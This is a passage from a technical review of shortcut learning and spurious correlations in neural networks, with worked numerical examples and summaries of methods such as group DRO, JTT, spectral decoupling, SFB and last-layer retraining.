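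They built datasets in which they could change each property separately. Every input combined a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time with a shortcut feature that was correct no more often. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its signal by a constant or passed the core feature through more layers of nonlinear transformation. Since even the statistically optimal classifier would rely on a correlated shortcut to some extent, they measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier did.

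When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the available feature even if it was a less predictive shortcut. In one set of tests, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's signal. Excess reliance on it grew as the researchers added layers. In other tests, networks with nonlinear activation functions relied on the shortcut more than linear networks did.

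Size alone can make a feature more available to a network. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on images of a circle and a square, whose colours each gave information about the label. When the circle was sufficiently larger than the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was the better predictor. This may be one reason networks use backgrounds instead of the smaller objects in front of them.

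For very wide two-layer networks, they derived a rule for how predictivity and availability trade off. Let a be the strength of a feature's signal and μ the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations, so that a larger μ means higher predictivity. A linear network shows no bias towards available features, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. If two features have accuracies of 90% and 85%, their μ values are 1.28 and 1.04, so a ReLU network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature when its signal is more than about 1.24 times as strong.

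This rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference between the two features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The result therefore doesn't show that a 24% stronger signal makes a practical network ignore the better feature.

The experiments on more natural images are stronger evidence that availability matters in practice. Hermann and colleagues sampled Waterbirds images so that the type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Accuracy rose when they enlarged the birds, or removed patches of the background or its colour. These changes don't require a different training objective, but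 they do require knowing that the background is the problem.

### Features that do not predict the label

A network can also fail because of a feature that has no correlation with the label. In one experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, most photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a minority had a greenish one, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. A ResNet's accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when all the test images were greenish. The researchers attributed the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels.

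*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism that doesn't require background features to correlate with the label. In its model, core features determine the label, and background features have the same distribution in both classes. During training, each neuron in a ReLU network tends to become active for one class and inactive for the other. Suppose a neuron responds to cows. Images of cows strengthen its connections to everything they contain, including the brightness of the sky. Images of camels have equally bright skies, and would weaken the connection to brightness by the same amount if the neuron were active for them. Because it is inactive, they have almost no effect on the connection.

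The neuron thus learns a mixture of cow features and brightness. This does no harm in training, where brightness varies within its usual range. But if the test images are much darker, the neuron receives less input and may not respond to a cow at all. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can in this way reach almost zero loss on the training distribution and still have a substantial loss when the background features shift. In a linear network, the effects of the two classes cancel, so the problem does not arise.

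One way to try to fix a model is to balance its data so that, for example, cows and camels appear equally often on grass and sand. The background then no longer predicts the label, but a ReLU network may still learn it. In one check, researchers surrounded CIFAR-10 photographs with red pixels whose pattern was unrelated to the class. When visualised, the features that a ResNet learned from these images differed clearly in colour from those of a ResNet trained on the original images.

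Zhang and colleagues' broader evidence is harder to interpret. They trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of large pretrained models such as CLIP, which cope well with distribution shift. The new networks performed about as well as the originals on the training distribution, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary models and the pretrained ones, and they did worse on two of the other datasets. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this, because any in the representations should affect both sets of networks.

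That conclusion seems right, but the experiment does not isolate feature contamination as the cause. The new networks had to match the originals only on images from the training distribution, and two models that agree there can differ elsewhere for many reasons. The researchers did find that neurons in the new networks had become more selective for particular classes, as their theory predicts, and that this selectivity was weaker on shifted images.

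### Simplicity bias as compression

So far, the amount of training data has played little part in these explanations. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that it determines which feature a network uses. They start from the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. Imagine sending someone the labels of a set of images that they already have. One can first send a model and then send the corrections needed to recover the labels from its predictions. The expected total cost, apart from a constant that is the same for every model, is

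total cost = L(p) + N · D(p)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, and N is the number of training examples. D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label when using p instead of the true label probabilities. A simple but inaccurate model has a low L and a high D. Since only the second term grows with N, a larger dataset favours more accurate models, however complex they are.

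For example, a model based on colour might take 100 bits to describe plus 0.25 excess bits per example, while one based on shape might take 1,100 bits plus 0.05 per example. The shape model takes 1,000 more bits to describe but 0.2 fewer per example, so the preference switches from colour to shape at N = 1,000/0.2 = 5,000 examples. With fewer examples, colour gives the shorter total description even though it predicts the labels less well.

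A third model might predict even better by identifying the environment of each image. It could, for instance, recognise hospitals from marks on their scans and apply a different rule to each. Suppose that this costs 5,100 bits plus 0.01 per example. The total costs in bits are then:

| Training examples | Colour | Shape | Environment cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 | 1,150 | 5,110 |
| 5,000 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 5,150 |
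| 20,000 | 5,100 | 2,100 | 5,300 |
| 100,000 | 25,100 | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| 500,000 | 125,100 | 26,100 | 10,100 |

Shape requires the fewest total bits only between 5,000 and 100,000 examples. The theory predicts a lower threshold, above which a network abandons the simple shortcut, and an upper one, above which it relies on complex cues that may fail in a new environment. More data helps when it takes the network past the lower threshold, but can hurt when it takes the network past the upper one. Making colour less reliable in training, for example by adding more varied environments, moves the lower threshold down. If relying on colour took 0.45 excess bits per example instead of 0.25, the network would switch to shape at 2,500 examples.

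Shape may also never be the preferred feature, however much data there is. If the environment cues took only 1,200 bits to describe, the preference would switch directly from colour to those cues at about 4,600 examples. And if colour and shape both predicted every label perfectly, neither would need extra bits to encode the labels, so the simpler feature would be preferred at every N. This matches the result on the joined MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

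To test the theory, Marty and colleagues adapted Coloured MNIST. They reversed the link between colour and label in one of two environments, so colour alone helped predict the label only when one environment was more common. In some versions, they also marked a column of pixels at the edge of each image with one of a set of random patterns specific to that image's environment. A network that memorised the patterns could identify each image's environment and then use colour to predict the label exactly.

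The researchers estimated L(p) by training networks on growing sets of data in which only one type of feature was informative, and adding up how much worse each network predicted new examples than the final network did. A feature is simple in this sense if a network can learn it from few examples. They then trained ordinary networks on different numbers of the full images and used shuffling to find which feature each network relied on most.

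The networks switched as predicted in both directions. In one experiment, colour matched 75% of labels and shape matched all of them, and networks moved from colour to shape as the dataset grew. In another, colour alone was uninformative, shape matched 85% of labels, and each environment had 50 watermarks. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermarks at large ones. With more watermarks, networks switched away from shape only at larger dataset sizes, because they had more patterns to memorise. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

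The agreement is impressive for a theory with such a simple formula, although the predictions use measurements from the same kind of network. The theory can therefore predict when a network will move from colour to shape, but it does not explain why colour is easier to learn. Gradient cancellation and availability address that question more directly.

The tests were also small, using networks with two hidden layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels, because estimating L(p) requires training many networks from scratch. The theory assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, so it predicts abrupt switches. The networks instead changed gradually and used a mixture of features near the thresholds. Marty and colleagues expect such mixtures to be more common in real tasks, where many features each predict part of the label. Estimating the thresholds also requires knowing the candidate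 features in advance.

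## When does suppressing the dominant feature help, and when does it hurt?

Training a model to ignore the feature that dominates its predictions can raise or lower its test accuracy. The effect depends on how that feature relates to the label at test, and on what the model would use instead. The correlation between the feature and the label may stay as strong as in training, disappear or reverse. The feature may also be absent, as colour would be if all the test images were grey.

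### A worked example

Suppose two labels are equally common. Colour indicates the correct label in 85% of training images and in a share q of test images. Shape does so in 75% of images in both sets. Given the label, the two features are independent, so an error in one makes an error in the other no more or less likely.

With only these two features, the best rule for the training data follows colour whenever the two disagree, so shape never affects its predictions and its test accuracy is q. A model without colour would follow shape and score 0.75. Dropping colour therefore helps whenever q is below 0.75, even if colour still predicts the label better than chance.

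Now add a second core feature that is also right 75% of the time and conditionally independent of the others. When the two core features agree, they favour their label by odds of 9 to 1, while colour's odds are only about 5.7 to 1. The best training rule is now a majority vote. Both core features are right in 56.25% of images, and colour cannot change the outcome there. They disagree in 37.5% of images, where colour decides. The accuracy of the vote is therefore

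0.5625 + 0.375q

Without colour, the model has to guess when the core features disagree, so it scores 0.5625 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75. Dropping colour now helps only if q is below 0.5.

| Colour at test | One core feature, with colour | Two core features, with colour | Either model without colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation kept (q = 0.85) | 85% | 88.1% | 75% |
| Falls to chance (q = 0.5) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
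| Reverses (q = 0.1) | 10% | 60% | 75% |
| Absent, and the model treats every image as green | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The thresholds differ because the model relies on different things once colour is suppressed. With one core feature, it uses that feature, which is right 75% of the time. With two, colour matters only when the core features cancel out, and without colour the model guesses at random in those cases.

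The threshold also depends on whether the model is judged by accuracy or by cross-entropy loss. If the majority-vote model reports the probabilities that are correct for the training data, dropping colour lowers its loss whenever q is below about 0.70. At q = 0.6, the model with colour is right more often than the model without it (78.75% against 75%), but it is so overconfident that its loss is higher (0.57 against 0.46). Someone who acts on the probabilities therefore has reason to drop colour at higher values of q than someone who needs only the most likely label.

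### When the feature is absent

In the table, an absent feature looks no worse than one at chance, but only because the labels are equally common. If the model treats every grey image as green, colour always counts towards label 0. The majority vote is then right on 93.75% of images with label 0 and 56.25% of those with label 1. If 80% of the test images had label 1, this model's accuracy would be 63.75%, while the model without colour would still score 75%.

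*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a competition to distinguish AI-generated solutions from human-written ones. All the training texts were about mathematics, but 84% of the test texts came from other fields, mostly business. Condrey defines a feature's "fire rate" as the share of texts on which it takes a value other than its default. A feature that detected the heading "Final Answer:", which the language model DeepSeek-R1 often writes, had a fire rate of 93.6% in training and 0% at test. For a feature that detected answers in a LaTeX box, the rate fell from 99% to 29.3%. Measures of vocabulary, such as the proportion of words that occur only once, had a fire rate of 100% in both training and test.

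A classifier built from decision trees scored 0.97 on validation texts and 0.69 on test texts (macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights the classes equally and has a maximum of 1). Condrey then removed five features that never appeared in the test texts and added seven vocabulary measures. The validation score fell to 0.886, but the test score stayed at 0.69. Removing the absent features made the validation score less misleading but did not improve the classifier. The final system, which scored 0.85, combined the predictions of two large language models and used the tree classifier only when they disagreed.

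The vocabulary measures themselves raised the validation score by 0.172 and the test score by only 0.009. A high fire rate shows that a feature is present at test, but the feature may no longer predict the label.

In a trained classifier, a feature that never fires can still count as evidence through its default value, so Condrey is not quite right that it contributes nothing. If most AI-generated training texts contain a certain heading, a text without it looks human-written. Consistent with this, Condrey's classifier erred mainly on the non-mathematical texts, where many features took their default values. A developer can often foresee the problem without test data. Condrey advises suspecting any feature whose definition mentions a particular text generator, output format or topic.

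### Worst case and average case

In the example with two core features, the vote's accuracy falls to 56.25% if colour is always wrong, while the model without colour always scores 75%. A developer who wants the best worst-case accuracy over all q should therefore drop colour, for the same reason that direct causes are the safest choice when the other variables can change arbitrarily. But if q is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the vote also averages 75%, so a developer who cares about average accuracy has no reason to prefer either model.

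The two criteria can also lead to opposite choices for the same range of test distributions. Suppose q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1. The vote averages 82.5%, so keeping colour is better on average. At q = 0.4 the vote scores only 71.25%, so dropping colour is better in the worst case. Accuracy rises linearly with q, so average accuracy depends only on the mean of q, while worst-case accuracy depends only on its lowest value.

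In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, causal features gave the best accuracy in new environments only when the shift was strong. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) makes a similar distinction between training methods. Under covariate shift, there may be no clear advantage to either ERM or IRM, but IRM can do better when p(y | x) varies a lot between environments.

| Assumption about the test data | Strategy it supports |
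|---|---|
| The correlation stays about as strong as in training | Use every feature |
| The correlation weakens, but the feature is still more accurate than whatever would replace it | Keep the feature |
| The correlation may fall below that level, and the worst case matters most | Drop the feature |
| The correlation varies over a roughly known range, and average accuracy matters most | Keep the feature if its average accuracy is above the threshold |
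| The core features are harder to recognise, but the correlation holds | Keep the feature |
| The correlation is unknown, but a stable core feature and unlabelled test data are available | Keep the feature and relearn its relation to the label |
| The feature may be absent | Make sure the model can predict without it |

### Removal can hurt even when the core features are sufficient

Colour is useful in the worked example because the core features are noisy. If they determined the label completely, colour would add no information, but dropping it could still increase the error when training data are limited, as Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*.

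They analyse linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the method chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. In their simplest example, the label y and the spurious feature s both depend on two core features:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂
s = z₁ + αz₂

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the smallest weights that fit give the prediction 2z₁, which ignores z₂. With the spurious feature s, they give z₁ + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 2. Substituting the formula for s turns this prediction into 2z₁ + αz₂. The correct weight for z₂ is 2, so the model with s is more accurate if α lies between 0 and 4, and less accurate if α lies outside that range. Whether s helps is therefore a matter of chance, since the training data contain no information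 about z₂.

Khani and Liang's general result has the same form. Let w be the weight that training gives to s, and let w* be the weight that would work best in the directions missing from the training data, taking into account how much the test inputs vary along each. Using s lowers the error exactly when w lies between 0 and 2w*.

Removing a feature s can increase error for one group and reduce it for another. Suppose that y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, with one training example in which only z₁ is non-zero. The model with s then predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, while the model without it predicts 2z₁. In a group where only z₂ varies, with a mean square of 1, removing s raises the expected squared error from 0 to 4. In a group where only z₃ varies, with the same mean square, removing s lowers the error from 16 to 4.

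Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature s can either increase or reduce the error, even when the data are balanced so that s and the target y are independent in both training and test. Removing one spurious feature can also make the model rely more on another. In one of their examples, two spurious features each have a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1.

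Their experiments with small neural networks show the same uneven effects. One network learned from 1,000 labelled photographs of celebrities to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. It also received a separate input that stated whether the person was wearing earrings. Khani and Liang compared it with a network that lacked this input:

| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it |
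|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All photos | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the input lowered average accuracy by one point but raised accuracy by almost 26 points for people who wore only earrings. In 67.8% of these photos, the person wears both lipstick and earrings or neither. The table implies that removal would raise average accuracy if that share fell below about 60% at test and the groups otherwise kept their relative sizes. Khani and Liang also tested the worst case for each photo by setting the earrings input to whichever value did more harm. The first network's accuracy then fell to 66.7%, while the second network's stayed at 82.5%.

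In another experiment, each image joined two handwritten digits, and the task was to identify the left one. The two digits matched in 90% of training images, and the network received the right digit's label as an extra input. Removing this input reduced accuracy from 96.6% to 94.8% when the digits matched and raised it from 53.4% to 64.1% when they differed. From these figures, removing the input improves overall accuracy when fewer than about 86% of test images have matching digits, a little below the training rate.

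The networks without the extra input could still detect the earrings or the right-hand digit in the image. The experiments therefore measure the effect of withholding a convenient label, not of erasing the feature. This probably explains why the second network still did much worse on mismatched digits.

With more training data, the difference between the two digit networks shrank, as the theory predicts, since more examples leave fewer directions unseen. Under Marty and colleagues' compression theory, however, more data favours complex environment cues beyond an upper threshold. Unlabelled data can also reduce the harm from removing a feature. Khani and Liang used the first lipstick network to label 50,000 more photos, then added these to the training data for a network without the earrings input. It scored 83.2% on average and 58.7% on people who wore only earrings, so it kept most of both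 advantages.

### When the core feature is hard to recognise

Tests of spurious features usually change the background and leave the object clear. But a camera may also produce a blurred picture of a keyboard on an ordinary office desk, and then the desk is useful evidence. In the worked example, suppose that the two core features are each right with probability p at test. Keeping colour changes the accuracy of the vote by

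p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

If colour is still right 85% of the time, it adds 13.1 points when p is 0.75 and 16.8 points when p falls to 0.6. If the colour correlation has reversed, poorer visibility increases the damage by the same factor.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, tested image models under both kinds of change. They pasted objects onto coloured backgrounds or natural scenes, usually giving each type of object its own type of background. In one test they paired clear objects with random backgrounds, and in the other they kept the usual backgrounds but degraded the objects with effects such as blur, fog and snow.

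Across 170 models per dataset, accuracy with random backgrounds was negatively correlated with accuracy with degraded objects (−0.94 on the coloured-background dataset and −0.88 on the natural-scene dataset). IRM and four other methods designed to improve generalisation across environments did better than ERM with random backgrounds. With degraded objects, all five did worse than ERM on the coloured-background dataset, and four of the five did worse on the natural-scene dataset. Testing only with random backgrounds would not have revealed these worse results.

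Ying and colleagues also changed how strongly ten trained ERM models used each kind of information. They shrank the part of the internal representation that encoded the background and retrained the final layer. On natural scenes, this raised accuracy with random backgrounds by 0.35 points and lowered accuracy with degraded objects by 0.92 points. The effects are small, but they show that how much a model relies on the background contributes directly to the trade-off.

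This trade-off can sometimes be avoided. Ying and colleagues trained another set of models with extra images. Some had random backgrounds, and others had the object blacked out so that the model had to name the background instead. On natural scenes, these models beat ERM by 1.5 points with random backgrounds and 1.9 points with degraded objects. They could still use the background as weaker evidence. The method needs background labels and object outlines, although automatically generated outlines worked about as well.

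### Keeping the feature and relearning what it means

A reversed feature can be as informative as the original. If colour predicts the correct label 10% of the time at test, a model adjusted for this could predict the opposite label and be right 90% of the time. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) shows how to detect such a change from unlabelled test data.

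Their method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), first learns a classifier that uses only stable features. At test, this classifier produces provisional labels, or pseudo-labels. A second classifier learns to predict them from the unstable features. Since the pseudo-labels contain errors, SFB corrects its output:

P(Y = 1 | U) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

Here U is the unstable feature, Ŷ is the pseudo-label, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the pseudo-labels' accuracies on examples whose true labels are 0 and 1. SFB estimates these accuracies from the stable classifier's probabilities, so it needs no test labels.

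In the worked example with one core feature, if each pseudo-label is the label that shape indicates, ε₀ and ε₁ are both 0.75. (SFB uses the stable classifier's probabilities instead, which changes the intermediate numbers but not the result.) In training, red usually meant label 1. If colour is right only 10% of the time at test, 30% of red images receive the pseudo-label 1. The formula gives (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 0.1, so SFB estimates that 10% of red test images have label 1. It can then combine colour and shape correctly by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the label's overall frequency. Accuracy rises to 90%, compared with 75% for shape alone and 10% for the original rule.

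Eastwood and colleagues prove that, given enough unlabelled data, this approach gives the best possible classifier for the test environment if the stable features keep their relation to the label and predict it at least slightly better than chance at test time, and if the stable and unstable features are conditionally independent given the label.

The last condition excludes cases where the features predict the label only in combination. If the label is the XOR of two independent features, neither predicts it alone, so the second classifier has nothing to learn. An error about which feature is stable would be more serious. Suppose colour is still right 85% of the time, but shape, which the developer believes is stable, is now right only 25% of the time. The same formula would estimate that a red input has label 1 with probability 15%, so the model would treat red as evidence against label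 1.

On Coloured MNIST with colour reversed at test, SFB scored 70.6% before adapting and 88.1% afterwards. IRM scored 69.7%, and a network trained on labelled test images scored 89.9%. Adapting also helped on a synthetic dataset that violated conditional independence, raising SFB's score from 74.9% to 88.6%. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation was weak in the test environment, or that some milder condition is enough for adaptation to work.

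The gains were smaller on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When sketches were the unseen environment, accuracy was 65.4% for ERM, 69.7% for SFB before adapting and 71.8% afterwards. On the medical dataset Camelyon17, all the methods performed about equally well when properly tuned. SFB also needs a batch of test data in which the correlation stays the same, so it can't relearn the correlation if images arrive one at a time, each from a different source.

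Unlabelled data can also help when a hidden variable affects both the features and the label. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, pooled regression learned a relation with the wrong sign. When they added summaries of each environment's inputs, such as the mean and standard deviation, the regression recovered the correct sign, although it still predicted less accurately than a model given the hidden variable.

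### The best degree of simplicity depends on the task

Developers often don't know which feature to suppress, and might instead try to weaken a network's general preference for simple features. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined when this helps by changing the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. ReLU, the usual choice, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Teney and colleagues searched for better functions by repeatedly training networks with a candidate function and adjusting that function to improve validation performance.

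The search barely improved image classification. When it started from ReLU, it ended with a function very similar to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. On the same images, networks that had to output the class as a number did better with irregular activation functions that produced more complex input–output relations. Learned functions also closed the performance gap between simple neural networks and decision trees across 16 tabular datasets, though the best level of complexity varied by dataset. On 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition, a single shared activation function raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

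Within image classification, the effect can also differ between tests. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the simplicity bias of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They used smoother activation functions, which made it respond less to fine detail. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 version's average accuracy on the original test set and two newer ones rose from 90.7% to 92.1% with this change, but its accuracy under a standard adversarial attack fell from 41.2% to 26.6%.

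On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photos from different camera sites, the ResNet versions did best on average with less smoothing. Chang and colleagues suggest that recognising animals in complex scenes requires more detail. The evidence for this is weaker because the gains were small and irregular. As smoothing increased, the ResNet-50 version's score at new sites went from 27.4 to 27.0 and then to 28.0. These datasets also don't isolate a spurious feature, so they test a general preference for simplicity rather than the removal of a particular shortcut.

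Teney and colleagues tested the joined MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, where a ReLU network relied only on the digit, as in the earlier experiments. They then learned one activation function for each half of the image, using validation data in which only that half predicted the label. Each function shifted the network towards that half without any change to the ambiguous training data. But even with the function learned for photographs, the network classified photographs less accurately than a network trained on photographs alone, and after enough training the first network again relied mainly on the digits.

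## Which training methods change the features a model uses, and how well do they work?

The learned activation functions depended on validation data that showed which half of each image to use. Most other methods need a similar hint. It can be environment labels, which invariance penalties use, a group label for every training image, a small balanced dataset, or one answer from a person. The hint often affects the results as much as the algorithm does.

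### Penalising large outputs

*Gradient Starvation* proposes spectral decoupling for networks that learn one feature quickly and neglect the rest. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on the network's output f(x). For labels y of −1 and +1, the loss on one example becomes

log(1 + exp(−y · f(x))) + (λ/2) · f(x)²

Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as correct outputs grow, so a network can always lower it a little by strengthening the feature it already uses. With the penalty, each example has an ideal output, and going beyond it raises the loss. If λ is 0.1, the ideal output is about 1.6, or 84% confidence. When the dominant feature is faint in some images and strong in others, the network's output is too low on the faint ones and too high on the strong ones, and other features can help correct both errors.

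The penalty cannot help if the features never vary in strength. In the earlier logistic model with features of ±3 and ±1, every example pushes the two weights in the same 3 to 1 ratio, with or without the penalty. If the stronger feature reverses at test time, the model trained with the penalty still makes the wrong prediction, though less confidently than the model trained without it.

On Coloured MNIST, spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% using the pooled training data. In the same comparison, IRM reached 67.1% using environment labels. The network trained with spectral decoupling still relied on colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits from the test images and left only the reversed colours, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ERM network. But its predictions from colour were less confident than the ERM network's, which were completely confident, so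 shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

The researchers acknowledge that they tuned every method in this comparison on the test environment. The result shows that the penalty can change which feature a model uses, but not that a developer without test data would find the right setting. On Lin and colleagues' MCOLOR, whose pooled data look the same, that setting would again favour shape, although colour is the stable feature there. Spectral decoupling implicitly assumes that the neglected features are more reliable at test than the dominant one. If the dominant feature stays reliable, neglecting the others can protect a network from overfitting.

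The method also worked on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond from dark hair. Hair colour correlates with gender, and blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The version used here had a separate penalty strength and target output for each of the two classes, so there were four settings to tune.

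### Weighting the worst group

If a developer already knows the spurious feature, the most direct approach is to train for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues do this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO):

min over θ of max over g of (average loss in group g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of the step size times that group's loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Examples from groups with larger weights change the model more. The method requires group labels for all training examples but not for test examples, and it is designed for test sets that contain the same groups in any proportions.

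At first, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy less than expected. A large network can fit every training image, so its training loss is close to zero in every group, and no group has a much higher loss for group DRO to reduce. With standard settings, group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ERM.

Group DRO did much better when the network was prevented from fitting the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, increasing the penalty on large weights from the usual 0.0001 to 1 raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6% but lowered ERM's to 21.3%. When a network cannot fit every example, ERM makes its errors in the small groups, where they add least to the average loss.

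Models also generalise worse on small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler alternative is to sample all groups equally often. After a wider search over settings, this method reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On MNLI, with groups based on negation words, it scored 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Some groups are harder to fit than others, so equal weights do not produce equal losses.

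### Upweighting an earlier model's mistakes

Labelling the group of every training image is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the errors of an ordinary model instead. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of passes through the data, and collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
2. Train a new network on all the data, with each of those examples repeated a fixed number of times.

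On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These 49 made up 19% of its errors, although waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the training images. The groups that the second stage's repeated images come from seem to matter more than the specific images. When the researchers replaced each misclassified image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%.

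Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM and group DRO on four datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

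On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO without group labels for the training data, though it did use group labels on a validation set to choose its settings. ERM also benefited from this tuning, which may explain why its Waterbirds score is higher than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported.

JTT assumes that an ordinary model's errors are mostly on examples where the spurious correlation breaks. If the dominant feature is the stable one, as in MCOLOR, the second stage gives extra weight to the wrong examples. It would also repeat any mislabelled images for which the first network's prediction differed from the incorrect label. If the correlation is perfect in training, the training set contains no exceptions for the first stage to find.

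### Large learning rates

Training can emphasise exceptions without a second network. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks relied less on spurious features when trained with larger learning rates, which move the weights further at each step. This held for several architectures, on synthetic datasets and on Waterbirds and CelebA.

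They explain this by what happens early in training, when the network has learned only the spurious feature. A large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, even on images where the feature misleads it. Suppose that the feature misleads the network on 2.5% of the images in a two-class task, and that the network's output has the same size on every image. If that size is 1, the misleading images account for about 10% of the total loss. If it is 5, they account for 95%. Training then mostly corrects the errors on these images, much as JTT's second stage does.

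In experiments with a ResNet18, the networks whose loss came to depend most on exceptions to the correlation during training were also the most accurate on test data without the correlation. This supports the explanation, although the evidence is an association across training runs. The paper's main plots rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

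A large learning rate relies on confident errors, which seems to conflict with spectral decoupling, since that method works by preventing large outputs. But the two methods suit different situations. Confident errors are useful only if the training data contain exceptions to the correlation, whereas spectral decoupling is meant for features that the network neglects because the dominant one is nearly always right. A large learning rate needs no group labels, but training becomes unstable if the rate is too high.

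### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO and JTT retrain the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this is often unnecessary. They trained networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds that varied the share of birds shown on their usual background, then tested the networks on ordinary images and on images with a plain grey background.

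| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Kirichenko and colleagues found that even a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds recognised birds almost perfectly in images with the background removed. The network had a good representation of the birds but gave the background too much weight. They also found that its output for an image was roughly the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. It should therefore be possible to reduce the background's contribution without damaging the bird's.

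Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) keeps every layer of a network trained by ERM except the last, which turns the internal features into a prediction. It fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small held-out dataset in which every group is equally common. This takes minutes on one graphics processor. Reusing training images for this step works considerably worse than using held-out ones.

The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have been able to recognise birds from the start. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a stricter test with networks trained from scratch on images that joined an easily recognised digit to a harder image, which was the core feature. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied only on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Logistic regression on their internal features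 could still recover what the harder image showed if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but was much less successful with photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit matched only 99% or 95% of the labels, logistic regression worked on the photographs too.

This agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that a network that relies on a simple feature can still represent a complex one. But DFR can only reweight features the network has learned, and if the complex feature is perfectly correlated with a much simpler one in training, the network may learn too little of it for reweighting to help.

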